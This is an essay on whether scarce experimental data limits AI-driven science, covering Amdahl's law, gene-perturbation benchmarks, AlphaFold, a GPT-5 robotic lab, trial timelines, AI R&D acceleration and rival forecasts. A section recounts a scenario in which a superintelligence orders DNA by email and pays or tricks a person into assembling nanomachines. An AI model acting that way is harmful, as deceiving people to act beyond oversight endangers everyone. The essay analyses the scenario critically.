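In biology, unlike in some other fields, ideas have to be tested in a laboratory, as OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) points out. It describes a six-month project that connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing one protein by 40%.

### How much faster thinking speeds up a project

Suppose thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − p) + p/s years, so it speeds up by a factor of

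1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that they can share.

If thinking takes up half of a one-year project (p = 0.5) and becomes 100 times faster, the project takes 0.505 years, so it is about twice as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would make it exactly twice as fast. If thinking is 100 times faster and the reasoner also halves the time spent on experiments, the project takes 0.255 years and is 3.9 times as fast.

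| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 100 times faster | Experiments also take half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 17 |
| 99% | 50 | 67 |

The formula assumes that the experiments stay the same and happen one after another, but often they don't have to. In OpenAI's project, each mixture of ingredients had to incubate for about 20 hours, so testing 29,527 mixtures one at a time would have taken 67 years. The laboratory tested many at once and needed six months. Only experiments that depend on earlier results have to wait for them, and the project had six rounds. If the laboratory had had room for every mixture in a round at once, the incubations could have taken five days in total. More equipment or better organisation might therefore have shortened the work that took up most of the six months.

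A reasoner can also replace some experiments with simulations if the relevant law is known and enough computing power is available. Engineers can simulate the load on a bridge, but nobody can yet reliably simulate a cell's response to a drug. Old data can replace experiments too, and choosing experiments better might reduce the number needed by a factor of a few, as in the tests of experimental design. The formula shows why needing fewer experiments matters more than thinking even faster once thinking is already fast.

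### Why cells have no short law

A human cell has about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and the activity of each depends on some of the others. Suppose each gene responds directly to ten others. Naming those ten takes about 121 bits, so naming them for every gene takes 2.4 million bits, compared with 65 for a formula of 15 symbols. Specifying the strength of each effect would take more bits. Real networks have patterns that shorten the description, but evolution built these networks through a long series of accidents, and knowing some of the links may reveal little about the rest. If no short law describes a network, preferring short laws does not reduce the data needed to work it out.

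Biologists study these links by switching a gene up or down and measuring how the activity of other genes changes. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested how well seven neural networks predict these changes. Five were foundation models, which learn from large, general datasets before researchers adapt them to a particular task.

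In the first test, the models were given data on the effects of raising the activity of 100 single genes and 62 pairs in a line of leukaemia cells, and predicted the effects for 62 other pairs. The rival method added the two single effects on a logarithmic scale. If activating one gene doubles the activity of a third gene, and activating another triples it, this method predicts that activating both will multiply it by six. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this method.

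Adding up the separate effects of two genes can't predict cases where the combined effect differs from that sum. But the models didn't predict these cases any better than a method that always assumes nothing will change. They rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and those predictions were usually wrong.

In the second test, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that was never changed in their training data. None was consistently more accurate than the average of the known effects or a simple linear model. A linear model trained on the same type of experiment in another cell line was the most accurate. Earlier training on collections of undisturbed cells helped only slightly, as one might expect, since those data include no interventions.

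### Disagreement over the scores

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four data sets, all from cancer cell lines. But *Systema* tested ten data sets and also found that simple averages did about as well as established methods. The main reply, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, attributes these results to the scoring. It compared 13 measures of accuracy on 14 data sets and found that several common ones barely distinguish good predictions from useless ones. On the better measures, the neural networks beat the average and the linear model, and sometimes the sum of single effects.

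A score can mislead here. Suppose activity varies across genes with a standard deviation of 1, and an experiment typically changes each gene's activity by 0.1. A program that predicts no change will then have a correlation of 0.995 with the true result. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) similarly found that all the models it tested predicted overall activity well but did much worse on the changes, especially in a data set covering most of the genome.

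This type of error can make models look better than they are, so correcting it doesn't always help the neural networks. *The Delta Gap* (2026) scored only the changes and found that a trivial linear method still beat all the neural networks it tested, whose correlations with the true changes ranged from 0.08 to 0.21. Averaging the effects of the most similar known experiments also reached 0.21. When the researchers used the correct answers to choose the most similar experiments, the correlation rose to 0.59. The existing data therefore contained much more useful information than the models extracted, but choosing experiments this way requires already knowing the answers.

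A recent review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the dispute as unsettled. Since then, the evidence has shifted towards the neural networks. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (1 December 2026), Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues report that their model, CellGemma, captured 49% of the recoverable signal, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth. CellGemma learned from 564 million profiles of single cells and from experiments with 15,905 different interventions.

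To choose experiments, the researchers then had CellGemma rank 15,000 compounds by how much each might raise the amount of a certain protein on thyroid cancer cells. More of this protein would make the cells easier for engineered immune cells to attack. Laboratory tests confirmed that some of the compounds worked, but the effects differed between cell lines. The model could narrow down which compounds to test, but the researchers still had to test them.

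Predicting effects also differs from finding causes. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) cites a test in which models designed to predict an intervention's effect did little better than chance at inferring the intervention from its effect.

### What large archives made possible

Protein structure is the best-known case in which prediction replaced many experiments without anyone finding a short law. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and determining that shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the shapes in a blind test about as accurately as experiments measure them.

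It could do so because of two archives. The Protein Data Bank, founded in 1971, held about 170,000 structures by then. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure, they had cost about $17 billion. The other archive held amino-acid sequences from many species. Related proteins usually fold the same way, and when a mutation changes one amino acid, a second mutation often compensates by changing an amino acid that touches it. Positions in the chain that tend to change together are therefore probably close together in the folded protein.

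Physicists already knew the laws that govern the atoms in a protein, but using those laws to calculate how a chain folds takes too much computation. AlphaFold 2 predicts the folded structure with about 93 million learned parameters and contains no formula for folding that a person could write down. It learned from a great deal of data, so its success is poor evidence that a machine could do the same from very little.

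Gene experiments are harder to archive in this way. A protein's shape depends mostly on its sequence, so one measurement is useful to everyone who studies that protein, but the effect of changing a gene also depends on the cell type. With 20,000 genes and 200 cell types, there are four million single changes to test, and 200 million pairs of genes in each cell type. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) points out that some of the most interesting cells are difficult or impossible to test directly, because they are rare, won't grow outside the body or behave differently there.

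The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation in California, runs this annual competition to test how well programs can fill in the missing results. After the first round, the institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reported that models didn't yet consistently beat naive methods on all measures. In 2026, teams had to predict the effects of turning down 300 genes in three cell lines, having seen only undisturbed cells from those lines.

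According to 网易's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the leading teams started from real experiments on other cells and adjusted the results to the new ones. None relied on a neural network alone. Of the 300 genes, 298 had already been tested in two widely used cell lines. The sequencing company Illumina (2026), which had built an archive of experiments covering more than 200 cell lines, won with a score of 0.44. Two independent researchers came second with 0.33, using 222 public data sets from 128 studies. Much of their work was making results from different laboratories comparable before they predicted anything.

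Illumina's large lead may be due to its data or its methods, and the final scores don't show which. The second-place result shows that better use of existing data can sometimes make up for not having a laboratory, but the researchers still depended on thousands of experiments that others had run.

### Laboratories run by AI

Robots can make new data cheaper. OpenAI's project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which ran mostly in 2025, is among the largest in which a language model chose the experiments. The project studied cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-up cells. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the amount.

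1. GPT-5 designed plates of 78 mixtures, each in four copies. Software rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out.
2. The robots combined the ingredients, left them to react for about 20 hours and measured the glow.
3. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next plates.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report testing 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates over the six main rounds, and about 36,000 on 580 plates in total. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors.

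It is less clear how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. The new mixture costs about $1,280 a litre, compared with $1,676 for the old one, and produces 27% more protein. Cell contents and DNA made up more than 90% of the old cost, so most of the saving per litre must have come from using less of them. GPT-5 probably didn't choose these amounts, because the standard procedure fixed them for every mixture. The higher yield depended more on the ingredients it did choose, but the staff had also improved the DNA and cell contents in the meantime. Smith and colleagues took the old figures from the earlier paper, so differences between the laboratories may also have contributed.

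Before the fourth round, GPT-5 also got internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Results improved sharply in that round, but too many things had changed to say which was responsible. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, likewise cautions against giving AI all the credit.

People still prepared and loaded the materials, wrote the robots' instructions and bought the new ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. When copies of the same mixture gave results that varied by more than 40%, they changed the stock solutions until the typical variation fell to 17%. One of the best mixtures also produced only six of twelve other proteins in amounts large enough to see in a standard test.

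The project found a better recipe, which is a different task from finding a law. GPT-5 did suggest some general patterns, for example that adding a cheap buffer to stabilize the acidity greatly raises the yield, but Smith and colleagues say these need further testing. The project also used data from 36,000 mixtures, which is a large amount.

A much smaller system allows a more direct comparison of methods. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot chose dye mixtures, made them and measured their colour without human help, trying to match a target colour. Six runs of 48 mixtures each took a little over 24 hours, or about five minutes per mixture. A language model reached the target in fewer attempts than a standard optimisation program. This result is preliminary because there were so few runs and the task was so simple, but researchers can repeat the comparison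 quickly when each experiment takes five minutes.

Other systems leave more of the interpretation to the agent. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes one that chose chemical measurements within limits people had set, noticed failed experiments and ranked a group of oxidising chemicals. In *HERA* (2026), agents measured quantum devices made from atomically thin materials. When the researchers took away the background documents and left only the software tools, one model reached a different conclusion from the human expert. Another reached the same conclusion but relied on claims that its measurements didn't support. More measurements alone might not have fixed these problems, because the agents had lost knowledge they needed to interpret the measurements.

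Robotic laboratories are also getting bigger. The one at Carnegie Mellon University has 60,000 square feet and more than 80 major instruments, according to *The convergent laboratory* (2026). But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that in such demonstrations people still set the goals and supply the tools, and experts have to judge whether the results make scientific sense.

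### Steps that nobody can hurry

Robots can measure out liquids faster than people, but they can't make cells grow faster. Human cells in a dish typically take about a day to divide. Studies of whole animals and people take far longer, often because researchers are tracking a slow change in the body.

| Step | Typical length |
|---|---|
| Long-term toxicity study in rats | 6 months |
| Cancer study in rats | 2 years |
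| Phase 1 trial (safety and dose in a few people) | several months |
| Phase 2 trial (first evidence that the drug works) | several months to 2 years |
| Phase 3 trial (comparison in a large group) | 1 to 4 years |

The trial lengths come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Some of these steps can overlap, but using more rats does not shorten a two-year rat study.

Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December. If we count only the design as thinking, it took two of the 342 days between the genome's publication and authorisation, so instant thinking would have shortened the project by 0.6%. People also had to plan the trials and analyse the results, so thinking's real share of the time was larger. The design also relied on years of earlier research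 into related viruses.

The main trial had about 30,000 volunteers. At the first analysis, 95 had fallen ill with Covid-19, 90 in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccinated group. If the vaccine did nothing, each case would have been equally likely in either group. The 95 cases gave about 46 nats of evidence against that possibility, or roughly half a nat each, so about ten would have been enough for odds of 100 to 1.

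Doubling the number of volunteers would have produced the same number of cases in about half the time. But the FDA also wanted at least half the participants to have two months of follow-up after their last dose, to look for side effects, and more volunteers would not have shortened that period.

Researchers can avoid a long wait by measuring something that changes sooner. In trials of HIV drugs, they can measure the amount of virus in the blood after a few months instead of waiting years to see who develops AIDS. This works because earlier studies established how the amount of virus is related to the development of AIDS.

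Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of higher risk, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them, so doctors once thought it reasonable to expect that the drugs would save lives. In a trial reported in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

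## What scarce data implies for forecasts of AI progress

The heart-drug trial overturned a conclusion doctors had drawn from good data and a plausible theory. Forecasts of AI progress differ partly because people disagree about how often a much better reasoner would need experiments to correct its conclusions. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to get far more out of existing data than people do and to need few trials, even for technology nobody has built. Amodei expects AI to speed up science enormously, but within limits that experiments set. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, because people have to learn to use it and change their institutions around it.

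### Nanotechnology at the first attempt

In 2008 Yudkowsky described how a superintelligence with only an internet connection might build machines the size of molecules:

1. It learns to predict how proteins fold and designs some that work together as a simple machine.
2. It emails the DNA sequences to companies that make such molecules to order, some within 72 hours.
3. It pays or tricks somebody into mixing the vials that arrive.
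4. The proteins form a crude machine that takes instructions, perhaps as sound.
5. That machine builds better ones.

A critic later objected that even a reasoner that needs much less data still needs some. An engineer's new circuit board often works the first time because every chip on it behaves as its maker specified. Nobody has a catalogue of well-studied parts for a new kind of nanomachine, so the critic expected that developing one would take years of work in first-rate laboratories.

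Yudkowsky answered that people had used the same argument in 2008 against predicting protein structures. He had considered that the hardest step in the scenario, and had claimed only that a superintelligence could predict the structures of proteins chosen to be predictable. AlphaFold 2 later predicted the structures of natural proteins. This is a good reply to anyone who calls a problem hopeless because it looks complicated. But AlphaFold 2 relied on an archive of measured structures, and no comparable archive exists for machines that nobody has made.

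A simulation might replace the archive, since physicists know the laws that govern molecules, but exact calculations with those laws are feasible only for the smallest systems. Describing N electrons on a grid with K points in each direction takes K^(3N) numbers. For 28 electrons and ten points, that is 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, the most popular of which takes about 1,000 times as long for ten times as many electrons.

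An engineer who runs a company trying to build such machines argued that this approximation leaves out the weak attraction between neighbouring molecules, on which the designs depend. Simulated building steps had also given precise predictions that failed in the laboratory. The point about attraction is overstated, because chemists have long had corrections for it. But they check these corrections against experiments or against better calculations on small molecules, and neither guarantees that a correction will hold for an unfamiliar structure.

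Another participant asked whether 10,000 of the best scientists could design working nanotechnology with a billion years to think, a large but fixed amount of computing power and no experiments. This participant put the chance at perhaps 40%. The engineer was sure the scientists couldn't do it, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding behind their back.

The comparison overlooks that known laws determine how molecules behave, whereas nothing the guessers know determines the number of fingers. For parts small enough to simulate well, the scientists would lack computation rather than information. The engineer's case is stronger where the scientists would have to rely on published measurements, because many of these are wrong and it may be impossible to tell which without experiments.

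Defenders of the scenario also pointed out that a superintelligence needs only one design that works, so it can choose parts that are easy to predict. It could also try several designs at once, or build tests into the plan. Suppose a design has 100 untested steps. If each step has a 99% chance of working, the whole design has a 37% chance. If each has a 95% chance, the whole design has only a 0.6% chance. With a hundred independent designs at that 0.6% chance, there would still be a 45% chance that at least one works, but if they all rely on the same faulty approximation, they will probably fail together. Even one round of experiments can be very useful, because testing the steps separately first would reveal the fault.

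### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei lists scarce data among the things that can limit progress however intelligent AI becomes. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligence would help much except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He expects AI to get around some other limits eventually, such as by finding cell experiments that replace animal tests.

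For biology, he guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and that a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His main example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system known since the 1980s. Scientists took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

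The example is weaker than it sounds, because scientists spent part of those 25 years on necessary experiments. They didn't show until 2007 that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses, and they were still identifying essential parts of it in 2011. A better reasoner might have proposed those experiments much earlier, but somebody would still have had to run them.

Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. Both are speed-ups of about a hundredfold, but the one-year deadline is harder to meet when experiments must run in sequence. A project that needs four year-long experiments in a row takes at least four years, but thousands of such projects can run in parallel and all finish in that time.

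### Contact with the world

In a set of slides, Narayanan describes "speed limits at every stage" between a new method and its effects. Developers have to turn the method into a reliable product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Narayanan compares this with the electrification of factories. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and they took decades to rebuild their factories around many small motors.

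In this account, data are scarce because much of what a product has to learn appears only when people use it. A self-driving car, for example, has to learn from rare situations on real roads, but its makers can't safely deploy millions of cars until the cars handle those situations well. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* applies the argument even to self-improving AI, because many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI.

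The three positions conflict less than their timescales suggest, because they are about different things. Yudkowsky's scenario is about what one superintelligence could do if it wanted to avoid the usual institutions. Amodei's forecast is about discoveries and treatments, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is about the whole economy. A cure could arrive in 2032 and take another twenty years to reach most patients without contradicting Amodei's forecast or Narayanan and Kapoor's.

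They do disagree about how much can still be learned from existing data about questions the data weren't collected to answer, and about how many experiments must be done one after another. Yudkowsky thinks a good enough plan needs very few, Amodei thinks a modest number are needed, and Narayanan and Kapoor think there must also be a long series of lessons that come only from use. They also disagree about whether AI will soon overcome its own weaknesses, such as its need for so much training data. The answer depends on AI research, which also requires experiments.

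### Experiments that run on computers

AI researchers can rarely determine by reasoning alone whether a new training method will be better. They have to train a model with it and measure the result. These experiments need no cells or patients, and researchers can copy them exactly, but they use computing power, and the largest take months.

In autumn 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, got an unusual look at such research when it spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration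 over the next year.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

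Training compute is also different from the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy more of the second kind. Tadepalli uses this formula for the speed of software progress:

speed = (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

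If labour and computing power both double, progress is twice as fast, but labour accounts for only 55% of the increase. Allowing for growth in computing power, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration at less than half. One could still credit AI with the extra computers if Anthropic bought them because AI had made its researchers more productive, but progress would then depend on the company's ability to keep buying them.

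Unlike the bottleneck formula for research projects, this formula has no ceiling, because enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. The table compares the two formulas for a fixed supply of computers, assuming for the bottleneck formula that labour takes up 55% of a project's time.

| Research labour | Speed by Tadepalli's formula | Speed by the bottleneck formula |
|---|---|---|
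| 4 times as much | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 times | 45 | 2.2 |

A doubled pace fits both formulas. The first requires 3.5 times as much labour and the second 11 times, and nobody outside the company knows how much labour AI has added. As with the twelve-node networks in Unsatz, two laws that nearly agree over the observed range differ greatly beyond it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The acceleration would soon stop under the bottleneck formula if the supply of computers were fixed.

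### Which parts of AI research the tests cover

More labour helps only if AI can do the kind of work that research needs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured how long people need for the tasks that models can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length doubled every four months in METR's original results. In the update, METR added far longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

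The same project included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check.

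The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research than elsewhere. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, but an AI company mainly wants methods that improve its models, and it can measure the improvement. One measure is a model's error at predicting text it hasn't seen. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he suggests others, such as how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or how fast an AI trained on nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

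Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced than the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that better software can keep speeding up research on a fixed stock of computers and real-world data. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that such a feedback loop will produce an enormous jump within three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

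By Tadepalli's formula, if better software doubles the research that AI can do while the number of computers stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. If the next doubling takes more than 1.46 times as much work as the last one did, it will take longer, and the feedback loop slows down. If the better software also halves the computing power each experiment needs, the threshold rises to 2. Erdil doesn't dispute that such a loop could exist, but thinks the evidence is too weak to expect it to continue through many doublings.

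### How much a model can learn from limited text

Forecasters also disagree about how much training data AI will need. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age thirteen, while large language models learn from trillions. Kokotajlo expects this inefficiency to disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research. If it doesn't, AI may stay weak in fields with few records to learn from.

The simplest way to get more from a limited text is to train on it repeatedly. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the effect in 2023 with about 400 training runs. They found that r repetitions after the first pass are worth about as much as

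1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4))

times the original amount of fresh text.

| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.6 times |
| 40 | 15.2 times |
| Unlimited | 16.4 times |

The first few repetitions of the training text are almost as good as new text, but later ones add very little. The formula overestimates the benefit of long training, because a model can start to memorise its training text and get worse at predicting other text.

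In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. They trained several models separately on 200 million tokens, with a penalty on large parameters about 30 times the usual strength, and averaged their predictions. They estimated that, with enough computing power, the best combination would match a standard method trained on about five times as much text. A single smaller model trained to imitate the group kept most of the benefit of averaging.

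Another group, led by Mihir Prabhudesai, tested models that learn by filling in randomly hidden words. Each pass through the text hides different words, so the model has something new to predict each time. These models kept learning well from repeated text for up to about 100 passes, though they needed more computation than ordinary models.

These results support Yudkowsky's view that present methods are far from using data as well as possible. The methods extracted more from the text by using more computation, without adding any information to it. But a factor of five is small compared with the gap between a model and a child, and 200 million tokens is tiny by the standards of current models.

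Choosing better text has also helped. Patel describes a 2026 study with the Princeton student Jerry Han that compared data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating artificial text, work that AI might soon do. Artificial text can state what follows from known facts but can't supply the results of experiments nobody has run.

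A trained model can nevertheless learn some things from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Shivam Garg and colleagues showed in 2022 how this ability can arise. They trained a transformer on about 32 million made-up problems, each a series of examples from a different formula that multiplied 20 inputs by 20 hidden weights and added the results. For a new formula of this type, the transformer needed only slightly more than 20 examples to predict well. No method could do much better, since finding 20 unknown weights takes 20 exact examples.

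The network had learned how to solve such problems during training, so it had to learn only the formula's weights from its prompt. In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues varied the number of different formulas in the training data. With too few, the network treated a new formula as if it were one it had already seen. It learned new ones properly only after training on more than ten thousand formulas. Quick learning from a prompt therefore suggests that a model will do well in a data-poor field that resembles what it has read about, but it is much weaker evidence about a field that works in an unfamiliar way.

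### What would count against each position

None of the forecasters gives a separate prediction for each type of field, but their arguments imply roughly the following.

| Type of field | Yudkowsky | Amodei | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, accurate simulation | New designs work almost at once | Very fast progress until somebody has to build something | Fast invention, slower adoption |
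| Large archives | Many discoveries without new data | Many overlooked connections, then new measuring tools | Useful tools that need long testing in practice |
| Slow experiments | A few well-chosen tests are enough | Perhaps ten times faster, with an unavoidable delay | Trials, laws and habits set the pace |

Fields with large archives offer a good test of Yudkowsky's position. Researchers could give successive models the same old records and ask them to predict the results of later experiments. If the predictions stopped improving while the models kept getting better at mathematics, there would probably be little left to infer from the records, which would count against his position. Steady improvement from the same records would instead count against the view that existing data are nearly exhausted. His position would also be weaker if designs from much stronger models still failed at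 their first trial as often as human designs do.

The rate of major new methods in biology, which Amodei puts at about one a year, is a test of his forecast. If AI did most of biologists' work for five years and that rate hardly changed, he would have overestimated what intelligence can add. If biology instead made a century of progress in one year, he would have overestimated how much experiments slow it down.

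If hospitals, factories and government were using AI reliably within a few years, that would contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's view. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment. In November 2026, Patel still complained that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't edit his videos.

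Some forecasts about AI research can be checked sooner. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by the end of that year, AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
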